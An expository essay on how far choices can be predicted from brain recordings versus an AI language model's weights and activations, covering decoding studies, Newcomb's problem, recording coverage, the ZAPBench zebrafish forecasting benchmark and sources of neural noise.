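# Predicting Choices from Brain Recordings and from an AI's Weights and Activations

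## Two ways to predict a choice by looking inside the chooser

Most predictions about what someone will do rely on outward evidence, such as what the person did last time, what they say they want, or what other people do in the same position. Scientists can also measure the internal process that leads to a choice before the choice shows in behavior. Neuroscientists have tried this with human volunteers for decades. Researchers now do something similar with artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, which they can measure far more completely than a scanner can measure a brain. How much this improves the predictions is a separate question. The answer affects whether a developer can know what an AI system will do before releasing it, and it bears on an old philosophical puzzle about how to act when someone has already predicted your choice.

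In one example, a woman in a brain scanner has a button under each index finger and presses the left or right one whenever she feels the urge. In another, an AI agent restocking an office with printer paper has found two suppliers with similar prices and is about to order from one of them. In both cases, the predictor's task is to name the option before the chooser acts. The predictor can be any person or system, using any method.

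### How a language model arrives at an action

The agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and computes which text is likely to come next. The model splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a few simple operations and mixes in information from earlier tokens. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the layers compute from a particular input, so they change when the input does.

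A model's context is all the text it receives as input. The whole computation is a function, *p* = *f*(*c*; *W*), where *c* is the context, *W* is the weights, and *p* gives a probability for every token the model could write next. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who studies the insides of neural networks, compares the weights to a compiled computer program, which a machine can execute but a person can hardly read, and the network's architecture to the machine that runs it.

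Ordinary software then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. For example, after writing "I will order from", the model might give a probability of 0.7 to the first token of one supplier's name and 0.3 to the first token of the other's.

An agent is a model that runs in this kind of loop with tools attached. When the model writes text in a certain fixed format, the surrounding software treats it as an instruction, such as to run a search, open a page or send an order. The software carries out the instruction and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. The model therefore states its choice of supplier in a few tokens, but these may come after thousands of tokens of price lists and written reasoning.

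### Decoding and running

One way to predict a choice, whether made by a brain or an AI, is to use a decoder, a statistical rule that predicts the choice from measurements taken inside the system. To make one, a researcher collects many pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is the list of measurements at some moment before a choice and *y* is the choice that followed. The researcher uses a computer to fit the rule to some of the pairs, then tests it on the rest and counts how often it is right. Many decoders use a linear rule, which multiplies each measurement by a coefficient, adds up the results, and predicts "left" if the total is above some threshold and "right" if it is below. When there are two equally common options, blind guessing is right 50% of the time, so a useful decoder must be right more often than that.

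A measurement can help predict a choice without causing it. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, gives a medical example. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. An algorithm might use the headaches to predict that a patient's Parkinson's symptoms will improve, but a painkiller that removed the headaches would not undo the improvement.

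The woman in the scanner comes from an experiment in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008). Participants watched a stream of letters, pressed a left or right button when they felt like it, and then reported which letter had been on the screen when they made up their minds. Each went through ten five-minute runs. For each run, the team estimated one typical pattern of scanner signal for all the left presses and one for all the right presses. They took the part of these patterns that came from a small ball of brain tissue, fitted a linear rule to tell left from right in nine of the runs, and tested it on the tenth, rotating until every run had served as the test. They repeated this for many such balls and for 13 moments around the decision. Predicting a single press is harder than sorting these patterns, because averaging over many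 presses removes some of the noise.

Soon and colleagues found information about the coming choice seven seconds before participants reported making it, or up to ten seconds before, allowing for the slow blood-flow response that the scanner measures. *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions* (Soon, 2017) gives an accuracy of about 60% for this study and two successors, including *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011), which repeated it in a stronger scanner. The other famous study, *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex* (Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman, 2011), recorded from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients. With 256 neurons pooled across patients, its decoder scored above 80% at 700 milliseconds before the reported decision. But it was detecting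 that a decision to move was coming, by distinguishing the build-up of activity from earlier, idle activity. Only three additional patients chose between left and right.

The other way to predict a system's choice is to run a copy of the system. A predictor can load the same weights and context onto a second computer, run the program, and see which supplier gets the order. This requires the system's complete state, its complete input, and a machine that can reach the choice before the original does. It doesn't require past examples, a fitted rule, or any understanding of the system.

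A developer can do both with a language model, where a decoder that works on activations is called a probe. Brain scientists can only decode, because nobody can copy a living brain or restart it from an earlier state. The nearest thing to running a brain is a simulation based on a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Researchers have mapped the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and the more than 100,000 of the fruit fly, but the physicist Sean Carroll said on the podcast at Preposterous Universe that they are "nowhere close to human beings yet". The fly simulations are real progress, but they are far from predicting which of two buttons a particular person will press. The neuroscientist John Tuthill told The Transmitter, for *Connectomics 2.0*, that most published models so far have predicted simple functions that scientists already understood from recordings.

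### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is an old puzzle about predicted choices that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous. In the version in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), a player faces two closed boxes. Box A holds $1,000, and Box B holds either $1 million or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only Box B. A being that predicts choices with high accuracy has already put the million in Box B if it expected the player to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the player to take both. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* gives the two original arguments. One is that people who take only Box B tend to end up rich. The other is that the prediction is in the past and the contents of Box B are already fixed, so leaving the $1,000 behind looks irrational. Newcomb added a rule that players who try to decide by flipping a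 coin find Box B empty. Nozick remarked that people split almost evenly over what to do, and that many on each side think the other side is being silly. Slate suggests that the predictor could be a genie, God or a supercomputer that can scan your mind. Creature and Creator's *Newcomb's Problem* suggests a sophisticated brain scan and gives the experiments of Soon and Bode as examples.

### The argument from better access

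A scanner that is right 60% of the time makes a poor stand-in for Newcomb's being. An AI model seems to offer a much better one, and the reasoning goes like this:

1. Brain-based prediction is weak for four reasons. Scientists record only a tiny part of the brain, their instruments add noise, the brain itself behaves partly by chance, and nobody can run it again from the same state.
2. An AI model has none of these four defects.
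3. Therefore, inspecting an AI agent should predict its choices well.

Olah's 2021 note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, contains most of the material for the second step. It lists six advantages of studying artificial networks over studying brains, and the first is the most important for prediction. A neuroscientist can record from a limited number of neurons, with limited control over which ones, and can present a limited number of stimuli. A researcher studying an artificial network can record every neuron's responses to millions of inputs, without noise or fatigue. The neurons also stay unchanged, so the researcher can return to them later if a different recording is needed.

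Researchers can also read an artificial network's weights. Olah points out that even with a complete connectome, neuroscientists would not know how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. Two laboratories can also study the identical artificial network for years, whereas a neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it, because electrodes have to come out and human subjects go home.

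Researchers can also easily intervene by switching off any neuron or forcing it to a chosen value. Olah cites work in which researchers made a game-playing network unable to see one kind of enemy while it kept its other skills. Researchers can also start with random noise and adjust it until it strongly excites a given neuron, which helps separate what drives the neuron from what merely tends to appear alongside it. Finally, many neurons in image networks share the same weights, so there are fewer distinct ones to study. Olah counts about 1,000 in the early layers of the image network InceptionV1, compared with some 150 million neurons in the corresponding first visual area of the human brain.

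Olah's list includes answers to sparse recording, noisy recording and the inability to start again, but not to chance. The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts offers one in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), where he replies to people who doubt that anyone will ever understand neural networks. He calls the networks "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves" and argues that they should be much easier to understand than biological systems.

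Both writers are defending interpretability, the study of how networks work, and neither claims that a developer can forecast an agent's choices. Olah's examples in 2021 were mostly image networks, which take a picture and return a label, but the comparison has since moved to language models. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's report on the Cosyne 2026 conference, describes a keynote in which Olah told neuroscientists that language models are easier to study than the brain. The neuroscientist who wrote the report was irritated by much of the talk but agreed on this point, because researchers have all of a model's weights, can freeze and reset them, and can run far more controlled experiments than they could on a mouse.

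Even if all of that is true, the argument has weak points. Its first step is a claim about why the accuracy is 60%, which can't be inferred from the figure alone. The scanner may miss most of the activity that matters. Or the woman's brain may have settled nothing seven seconds before the choice, in which case even a perfect recording would show no more than a slight leaning. Fried and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of neurons and as the reported decision came closer, which is consistent with both explanations. Removing a defect improves prediction only to the extent that the defect was reducing accuracy.

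The step from brains to AI models needs to be checked one defect at a time, for the agent as well as for the model. Potts's word "deterministic" fits the function that turns a context into probabilities, but it does not obviously fit the random draw that follows. "Closed" is an odd word for the paper-buying agent, which reads web pages that other people can change. To repeat an experiment, a developer who restarts the agent from the same state also has to supply the same pages.

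Full access to a network's internals does not guarantee that its choices can be predicted. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, observe that people often call artificial neural networks black boxes despite having access to every internal component. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, similarly says that looking inside reveals billions of numbers, and that it isn't obvious how those numbers produce the network's output. It may be possible to predict choices without explaining them, as users of decoders generally do, but the decoder then has to work on choices unlike those in its training data, and the signal it detects has to reflect a decision and not just the options under consideration.

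The word "inspecting" in the conclusion also obscures the difference between decoding and running. Complete, noiseless recordings help a predictor who decodes, while copying and restarting help one who runs the model and observes its choice without having to read any activations. The same agent could be easy to predict by running and hard to predict by decoding. The player in Newcomb's problem may have reason to care which method the predictor used, because if it ran a copy, a second chooser has faced the same two boxes.

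## How much of the system is recorded, and when a small part is enough

The first problem with the argument from better access is that scientists record only a tiny part of the brain. If a predictor measures *M* of a system's *N* parts individually and at the same time, the recorded fraction is *r* = *M*/*N*. The natural part to count is the neuron in a brain and the activation in an AI model.

The largest human recordings of single neurons come from operating rooms, where surgeons have already opened the skull for medical reasons. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Adaptation of Neuropixels Probe Permits High-Resolution Neural Recording in Humans* describes adapting the Neuropixels probe, a thin silicon needle lined with electrical contacts, from its original use in small animals. The team tried it in nine patients and got good recordings from three. In two cases they recorded more than 200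 neurons for five to ten minutes, whereas older human electrodes usually pick up well under 150. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, so the recorded fraction, *r*, is about 200 / 86,000,000,000, or one neuron in 430 million, roughly the same as 19 people out of the world's population.

Newer probes reach deeper but hardly change this figure. *High-Density Multi-Depth Human Recordings Using 45 mm Long Neuropixels Probes* (Brown, Okorokova and colleagues, 2026) reports the first human use of a Neuropixels probe that can reach the hippocampus without removing the tissue above it. The probe has 4,416 contacts, but only 384 can record at once, the same number as on the earlier probe. The team recorded from nine patients for 5 to 21 minutes each. Seven of them were under general anesthesia, so those seven made no choices to predict.

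Musacchio's *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* returns to a 2011 survey in which Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons physiologists could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. At that pace, going from 200 neurons to 86 billion would take nearly 29 doublings, or about 210 years.

### What a scanner averages over

The scanner in the button-press experiments can cover the whole brain, but it doesn't measure individual neurons. It divides the brain into voxels, small cubes that are typically about 3 millimeters on a side, and returns one number for each. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) mentions a cubic millimeter of human temporal cortex in which researchers identified about 16,000 cells. At that density, a voxel of 27 cubic millimeters would hold about 430,000 cells.

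The scanner also blurs time. It detects changes in blood oxygen, which peak about five seconds after the neurons were active and take longer to fade. As a rough approximation, the signal from one voxel at time *t* is

*v*(*t*) = Σᵢ Σ_τ *h*(τ) · *a*ᵢ(*t* − τ),

where *a*ᵢ is the activity of neuron *i*, and *h*(τ) is how strongly activity from τ seconds ago affects the blood signal now. The sum over *i* adds up all the neurons in the voxel, and the sum over τ adds up several seconds of their activity.

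Suppose a voxel contains 1,000 neurons that are active before left presses and 1,000 that are active before right presses. If one group stops firing as the other starts, the voxel's total activity barely changes. But if the two kinds are unevenly mixed, some voxels respond slightly more before a left press and others before a right press, and a decoder can learn from those differences. This is why Soon and colleagues fitted their rule to patterns across many voxels. By the definition above, the scanner's recorded fraction is zero, even though it covers every region.

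### Animals with smaller brains

Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed what researchers can record in five species. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once in any of them. In the worm *C. elegans*, one team recorded roughly 150 head neurons, out of 300 or so in total, while the animals moved freely. In the larval zebrafish, a transparent fish a few millimeters long, researchers can record about 80% of some 100,000 neurons. In the mouse, they can record about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain. In humans, they record from extremely small volumes of the brain in clinical settings.

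An adult fruit fly has only somewhat more neurons than the young zebrafish, but its brain is harder to image because air-filled tubes run through it and scatter light. Researchers have imaged nearly the whole brain, but mostly too coarsely to tell individual cells apart.

These percentages also don't account for recording speed or chemical signals. The recordings that cover most of the zebrafish brain take about one image per second, roughly a hundred times too slow for its fastest neurons. A newer method takes more than 200 images per second, but it covers only 25,000 to 33,000 neurons, and its results come from a single fish. Brains also use hundreds of signaling chemicals, and sensors exist for only a small fraction of them, so even a recording of every neuron's electrical activity would miss part of the brain's state.

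### The same count for a language model

Qwen3.5-4B is a small language model whose weights anyone can download. It has 32 layers, and each layer updates a list of 2,560 numbers for every token. This list is the main pathway for information between layers. Reading it after every layer gives 32 × 2,560 = 81,920 activations per token. Ordinary software can also save the intermediate numbers that each layer computes, which brings the recorded fraction to 1.

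| System | Parts | Measured individually at once | Recorded fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 300 neurons | about 150 | about 50% |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 neurons | about 80,000 | about 80% |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 neurons | no whole-brain recording of single cells | no good figure |
| Mouse | roughly 100 million neurons | about 1 million | about 1% |
| Human | about 86 billion neurons | about 200 | 0.00000023% |
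| Qwen3.5-4B, main pathway | 81,920 activations per token | 81,920 | 100% |

An activation is much simpler than a neuron, so the table compares only how complete the recordings are, not how complex the systems are. It also shows what a developer could save, which is more than most would keep. At two bytes per number, the main pathway alone takes up about 1.6 gigabytes for every 10,000 tokens, and an agent comparing suppliers might read 10,000 tokens in a few web pages.

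A language model's next-token probabilities depend only on its weights and the context, so it has no equivalent of the fly's air tubes or the unmeasured chemicals. Anyone who has the weights can therefore record the whole system. In brains, though, recording only part of the system may not have limited prediction much.

### Why a few hundred neurons can be enough

An opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a country of 300 million as for one of 3 million, because the error depends mostly on how many people answer and how they were chosen. Gao and Ganguli (2015) make a related argument about neurons in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*.

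The argument rests on the idea of dimensionality. Suppose that during some task, two hidden quantities, *z*₁ and *z*₂, drive all the activity in a brain region. Each neuron responds to its own mixture of the two:

*a*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ₁*z*₁ + *b*ᵢ₂*z*₂ + noise.

The region may contain a million neurons, but its activity has only two dimensions. Without noise, any two neurons with different mixtures give two equations in two unknowns, which is enough to recover *z*₁ and *z*₂ if the mixtures are known. The other 999,998 neurons then add no information, but if the recordings are noisy, including more neurons helps because their errors partly cancel.

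Gao and Ganguli cite experiments on insects, rodents and monkeys in which far fewer dimensions than recorded neurons captured most of the variation in firing rates. They argue that this happens because laboratory tasks are simple. When a monkey reaches toward targets in different directions, only the direction and the time since the reach began vary. Neural activity changes smoothly with both, so similar reaches produce similar patterns, and the experiment can produce only a limited number of distinct patterns. They call a precise version of this number the neuronal task complexity and prove that the dimensionality of the recorded activity can't exceed it.

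They also work out how many neurons a researcher needs to record. If the hidden quantities are spread randomly enough across neurons, the number needed to recover the shape of the activity grows with *K* · log(task complexity), where *K* is the number of things that vary in the task. So for a given *K*, squaring the task complexity only doubles the number of neurons needed. Recordings from monkey motor cortex matched this prediction.

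That result applies to activity averaged over many repeated trials, but someone predicting a choice has only one trial to work with. For single trials, Gao and Ganguli derive a rough condition for decoding accurately. Let *D* be the dimensionality of the activity, *M* the number of recorded neurons, *P* the number of trials available for fitting the decoder, and SNR the strength of the signal relative to the noise in one neuron. It is enough that *M* and *P* are both larger than *D* and that

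SNR · √(*MP*) > *D*.

For example, if the activity has 20 dimensions and a poor signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, a researcher who records 200 neurons needs more than 200 trials, while one who records 400 neurons needs just over 100. The condition doesn't include the total number of neurons in the circuit, so recording only one neuron in 430 million is not in itself a reason to expect bad predictions.

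Fried and colleagues recorded 256 neurons. Even if these had all come from one patient, they would be only about one in 340 million of that patient's neurons, yet the decoder was good at detecting that a decision to move was close. Recording a tiny fraction of the brain can therefore be enough for good predictions, at least when the question is easy and the electrodes are in a suitable place.

### When a small part is not enough

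This argument depends heavily on the signal being spread out at random. Suppose that in a circuit of a million neurons, only 100 carry the difference between left and right. A random set of 200 neurons then has about a 2% chance of including any of them. If the circuit's overall activity is low-dimensional, the researcher might still recover its main patterns very well from those 200 neurons without learning anything about the choice.

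The neurons in a human recording lie along the path of one needle, and medical need determines where the needle goes, so they are not a random sample. Brown and colleagues placed their probes in tissue that surgeons were about to remove, or along the route of an electrode for deep brain stimulation. Recording more neurons along the same path does little to fix this, just as polling 400 people on one street instead of 200 does little to make the poll representative.

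Rare signals are also easy to miss. Researchers usually count the dimensions needed to account for a fixed share of the variation, such as 90%. A pattern that appears only when someone changes their mind at the last moment might account for 0.01%. It would fall outside the dimensions they keep, and a short recording might contain only two or three examples of it.

A small recording can also be enough because the task is simple. Gao and Ganguli's result explains why a few neurons are enough for reaches in eight directions, and it implies that richer behavior will need more. They recommend making experiments more complex before recording more neurons, since extra neurons add no new dimensions if the task stays the same. Pressing one of two buttons is about as simple as a choice can be. Choosing a supplier after reading several pages of prices and delivery terms probably involves many more dimensions,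 whether a person or an AI agent does it.

Recording everything would help in some cases. With all the activations saved, a predictor can't probe the wrong region or leave out the 100 parts that matter. It still has to find the relevant information in the recording, if that information exists.

### Recording most of a brain

If sparse recording were the main obstacle, forecasts should improve greatly once researchers record nearly everything. Stevenson and Kording's survey offers an early hint. According to Musacchio, they used the activity of simultaneously recorded neurons to predict when another neuron would fire. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so going from 100 to 200 helped about as much as going from 200 to 400. They expected the gains to level off once recordings included most of the relevant inputs.

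The larval zebrafish makes a much fuller test possible. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded one six-day-old fish for two hours. They held the fish in place above a screen while electrodes on its tail picked up the nerve signals for swimming. In some parts of the experiment, these signals controlled the movement of stripes on the screen, so the fish could "swim" without going anywhere. The nine conditions included flashes of light, rotating patterns and darkness.

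The recording covers 71,721 neurons, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate to be 70–80% of the fish's total. It has 7,879 time steps of 914 milliseconds each, which gives about 565 million measurements. Qwen3.5-4B's main pathway produces that many values in 6,900 tokens.

A forecasting program receives either the last 4 steps of activity (just under 4 seconds) or the last 256 (nearly 4 minutes) and forecasts every neuron's activity for the next 32 steps (about 29 seconds). The score at each step ahead is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the forecast and the recorded value over all neurons and starting times. In eight of the conditions, the team used 70% of the data for training, 10% for choosing between versions and 20% for testing. It kept the ninth, in which the left and right halves of the view turned light or dark, entirely for testing.

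The forecasts had two simple baselines to beat. One predicts that a neuron's activity will stay at its average over recent steps. The other predicts the neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the stimulus.

Most of the trained programs beat these baselines, but not by as much as one might hope from a recording of most of a brain:

- **One step ahead, short history.** The best program was a video model, which took in the three-dimensional images directly. In a companion paper, Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video*, put its error about 8% below that of the best program working from separate neuron traces. In the condition kept out of training, the advantage was about 6%.
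- **32 steps ahead, short history.** Fewer than half of the training runs (53 of 120, counting each condition separately) beat the lookup of earlier responses.
- **Long history.** Forecasts further ahead improved, and nearly all the programs did about equally well, with a simple linear one behind the rest. The video model's advantage was at most 2% at the first step and then disappeared.

The programs gained little from having data on all the other neurons, which is the most relevant result for the argument from better access. One program, Time-Mix, forecasts each neuron's activity using only that neuron's past activity. When given the long history, it did about as well as programs that could combine information from the whole brain.

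Immer and colleagues measured more directly how much it helps to know where each cell's activity belongs. They replaced each cell in the video with a uniform block showing its average activity, and the test error stayed at 0.0267 (measured as change in brightness relative to each cell's baseline). When they also moved the traces to randomly chosen cells, so that neighbors in the video were no longer neighbors in the fish, the error rose by about 2%, to 0.0272.

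The other neurons may contain little extra information. Over four minutes, a neuron's own history already reflects much of what the rest of the brain has been doing, and it includes several cycles of the repeating stimuli. This fits with low dimensionality, since neurons that follow the same few hidden quantities are largely redundant.

Another possible explanation is that the recording contains the information but the programs fail to extract it. Lueckmann and colleagues lean toward this and suggest that programs designed around connections between neurons might do better, especially once they have finished mapping the same fish's wiring. The recording has about nine times as many neurons as time steps. In Gao and Ganguli's terms, *M* is large and *P* is small. There are over 5 billion ordered pairs of neurons, so 565 million measurements are too few to estimate how each neuron affects every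 other without strong assumptions.

Immer and colleagues found some evidence that the amount of data matters. Adding about 14% more training data from the same fish reduced the error from 0.02573 to 0.02534, but training first on recordings from eight other fish didn't help. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a similar shortage of data in worms. Programs trained on recordings from 284 worms could forecast neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. Extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

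The slow imaging also limits how much the activity of other neurons can help predict a given neuron's activity. Signals pass between neurons in milliseconds, so one neuron's influence on another may be over before the microscope takes its next image. Some of the remaining error comes from chance and noise, and nobody knows the lowest error a perfect forecaster could reach.

ZAPBench scores forecasts of neural activity, not predictions of swimming, so its results don't show how well a nearly complete recording would predict what an animal does. A program could be poor at forecasting 71,721 separate values and still be good at telling whether the fish is about to turn left, because most of the activity may have nothing to do with turning. A program could also forecast most neurons well but miss the few that control the turn.

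These results weaken the idea that prediction improves in proportion to the fraction of the system recorded. That fraction is about 300 million times as large in the fish as in the human, yet a program that uses only one neuron at a time still predicts the fish's activity about as well as the other programs do when it has a long history to work from.

A developer fitting a probe to a language model faces a milder version of the same problem. A linear rule that uses all 81,920 activations from one token has 81,920 coefficients. With only 500 recorded choices, such a rule can almost always fit them perfectly, even if the labels are random. It may then fail to predict the next choice. The usual remedies are to use fewer activations, penalize large coefficients or collect more examples. The model's largest advantage over the fish is that more examples are easier to collect. Lueckmann and colleagues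 could record for only a limited time because the microscope's light damages living tissue (phototoxicity), but a developer can run a model on another 100,000 tasks overnight.

### Who has full access

All of this assumes that the predictor has the model's weights. The company that trained the model has them, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Qwen3.5-4B. That model's roughly 4 billion weights take up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they fit on a good home computer. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can also record every activation while the model runs.

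The developers of Claude, GPT and Gemini keep the weights of their leading models private. Customers send text and get text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. They can record none of the main pathway, which is less than the neurosurgeon's 200 neurons. They can still test the model many times and predict its choices from its outward behavior, as they could with a person. A rival company is in the same position unless it obtains the weights by agreement or theft.

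Other AI agents usually have no more access to an AI's weights and activations than human customers do. Two agents negotiating over a delivery of paper can see each other's messages but not each other's activations. Even if both run on the same model, neither normally has a tool for inspecting that model's weights.

Reproducing a particular agent's activations requires its context as well as its weights. Suppose the agent buying printer paper runs on Qwen3.5-4B, and one of the two suppliers knows this. The supplier can download the same weights and record everything the model does with any text the supplier types in. But only the buyer's side can see the context, which contains the buyer's instructions, the budget and the rival's quote. The supplier can try many guesses at this text to learn how the model tends to choose. Recording the activations behind this order would require the actual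 text.

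## Instrument noise, chance and unrecorded causes in the brain

According to the argument from better access, noise is also a reason for the poor accuracy of brain-based prediction. Neuroscientists use the word "noise" loosely. *Identification of interacting neural populations*, an article on statistical methods, points out that researchers apply it to variation they don't understand or that doesn't matter for their purpose, and adds that what counts as noise today will count as signal later.

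Suppose the scanner produces the same recording before two of the woman's presses, one left and one right. Any decoder that uses only these recordings must get one of them wrong. Her brain activity may have differed, but a scanner error made the recordings match. This is measurement noise, which comes from the instrument rather than the brain. Or the recordings may be accurate but incomplete. Perhaps her right finger had begun to ache before one of the presses, and the scanner didn't pick that up. The ache is an unrecorded cause, a real influence that looks like chance because nobody measured it. Or her brain may have been in the same state with the same inputs both times and still produced different presses, which would be intrinsic randomness.

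In symbols, the recording *x* and the choice *y* are

*x* = *m*(*s*) + *e* and *y* = *F*(*s*, *u*, *w*),

where *s* is the part of the brain's state that the instrument measures, *m* is how the instrument translates that state into a signal, *e* is measurement noise, *u* stands for the unrecorded causes, and *w* for intrinsic randomness.

More precise instruments reduce *e*, and instruments that cover more of the brain and body move influences from *u* into *s*. Neither improvement removes *w* from a prediction made before the random events happen. Once they have happened, their effects are part of the brain's state and an instrument can record them, so a later prediction is subject to less randomness.

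### Errors that the instruments add

Heartbeats, breaths, slight head movements and random variation in the scanner's electronics all change the signal. These changes can be as large as the difference between the signal before a left press and the signal before a right press. The scanner's delay and averaging also distort the signal, but they do so in much the same way every time, so they are not noise in this sense.

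Many animal experiments, including the zebrafish recordings in ZAPBench, measure calcium as a stand-in for spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send to each other. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, and researchers modify the animal's cells to make a protein that glows more brightly when calcium is present. The glow takes from a few tenths of a second to several seconds to fade, depending on the protein, so it's hard to tell three spikes in quick succession from two. A single spike may brighten the cell too little to stand out from the random variation in the light that reaches the microscope.

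Electrodes detect spikes directly, but one contact usually picks up several neurons. Software assigns each spike to a neuron based on the spike's shape and which contacts detected it. This works worst when many neurons fire together, because their spikes overlap. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) warn in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* that software is then likely to miss spikes or assign them to the wrong neuron, and that a few such mistakes can make a very regular neuron look erratic.

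A standard formula gives the cost of random measurement errors. The reliability *R* of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from the thing being measured, so it is 1 for a perfect instrument and 0 for one that produces only noise. If *r* is the correlation between two quantities, then

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂).

Random errors leave the covariance of the two quantities unchanged but spread the measurements out more. Since a correlation is the covariance divided by both spreads, the correlation shrinks.

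We can apply this to the button presses by modeling the woman's choice as a leaning that follows a bell curve, with a left press on one side of zero and a right press on the other. Suppose the true activity in some brain region has a correlation of 0.8 with this leaning, the scanner's reliability is 0.4, and the leaning is known without error. The observed correlation is then 0.8 × √(0.4 × 1), or about 0.51. If the recorded activity also follows a bell curve, a predictor who guesses from its sign is right with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, which is 80% with a perfect scanner and 67% with this one.

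The same calculation works for a decoder with 60% accuracy, like those in the button-press studies, where the observed correlation is 0.31. If the reliability is 0.4, the true correlation is 0.49, and a perfect scanner would raise the accuracy only to about 66%. The reliability would have to be as low as 0.1 for measurement noise alone to reduce the accuracy of a perfectly predictive signal to 60%. These reliabilities are invented for illustration, but the calculation shows that instrument noise can be a serious problem without being the main reason for a poor score.

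The formula assumes that the errors are independent of the choice. If the woman tends to tilt her head slightly before left presses, the resulting error predicts the press, and the decoder's score goes up for a reason unrelated to her brain activity.

### Chance inside neurons

Some of the brain's variation starts with individual molecules. A neuron's spikes depend on ion channels, which are protein pores that let charged atoms through its membrane. According to *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels*, a channel switches between open and closed in less than a millionth of a second, and the random motion of molecules due to heat triggers the switch. The voltage across the membrane changes the probability of a switch but doesn't determine exactly when it happens.

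In a large neuron, this randomness averages out because so many channels take part in each spike. The squid's giant axon, a nerve fiber, can be a millimeter thick. Most local connections in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, run through axons about 0.3 thousandths of a millimeter thick. At that scale, random channel openings can shift a spike's arrival by around a millisecond. In an axon about a third as thick, single channels opening by chance would trigger so many false spikes that the axon would be useless for communication. The thinnest axons in nature are close to this limit.

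Transmitter release adds more randomness. When a spike reaches a synapse, the junction with the next neuron, the synapse may or may not release a packet of chemical transmitter. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) puts the probability of release for one common type of connection at about 50% in slices of brain tissue and about 10% in a living animal.

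Nolte and colleagues also tested how much difference such events make, using a detailed simulation of a small piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the simulation's complete state and resumed it twice, changing only the random numbers that determined, for example, whether a synapse released transmitter. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages differed more than half as much between the two runs as between unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, no trace of the common starting point was detectable. The runs diverged almost as fast when only transmitter release was random, but much more slowly when only the ion channels were.

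Nobody can do this experiment on a living brain, and here it was only simulated. The simulation's builders added randomness at strengths that match laboratory measurements, so the result shows what randomness of that size would do to the circuit.

How much randomness counts as intrinsic also depends on what counts as the brain's state. Heat is the movement of molecules, so someone who knew every molecule's position and velocity might, quantum effects aside, predict many of the channel openings. Those openings would then count as having unrecorded causes. But they would still look random to someone who knew only every neuron's voltage and chemistry, which is already far more than any instrument can record.

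### What one extra spike does

A missed packet of transmitter is a tiny event that would hardly matter if its effects faded. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, tried to find out whether such effects fade or grow. They worked with anesthetized rats in the part of the cortex that receives touch signals from the whiskers.

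The team attached a fine glass pipette to one neuron at a time and injected tiny pulses of current, shaped like the input from another neuron. In 40 such experiments, they counted how often a pulse led to an extra spike within 5 milliseconds. The probability rose by about 0.061 for each picocoulomb of charge. From earlier studies, they took the charge that a neuron receives when one of its neighbors fires, about 0.31 picocoulombs. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 0.019 that one extra spike in a neuron will cause an extra spike in any particular neuron it connects to. A neuron in this area connects to about 1,500 others, so the expected number of extra spikes is

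0.019 × 1,500 ≈ 28.

The figure of 28 is therefore a calculation, with a margin of error of 13 either way. In a second set of experiments, the team tested whether the effect was big enough to detect by making single neurons fire, using 13,000 pulses in all, and recording nearby neurons with a 16-contact probe. In the first 10 to 20 milliseconds, the neighbors' firing rate rose by 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second, close to the calculated 0.04 to 0.08.

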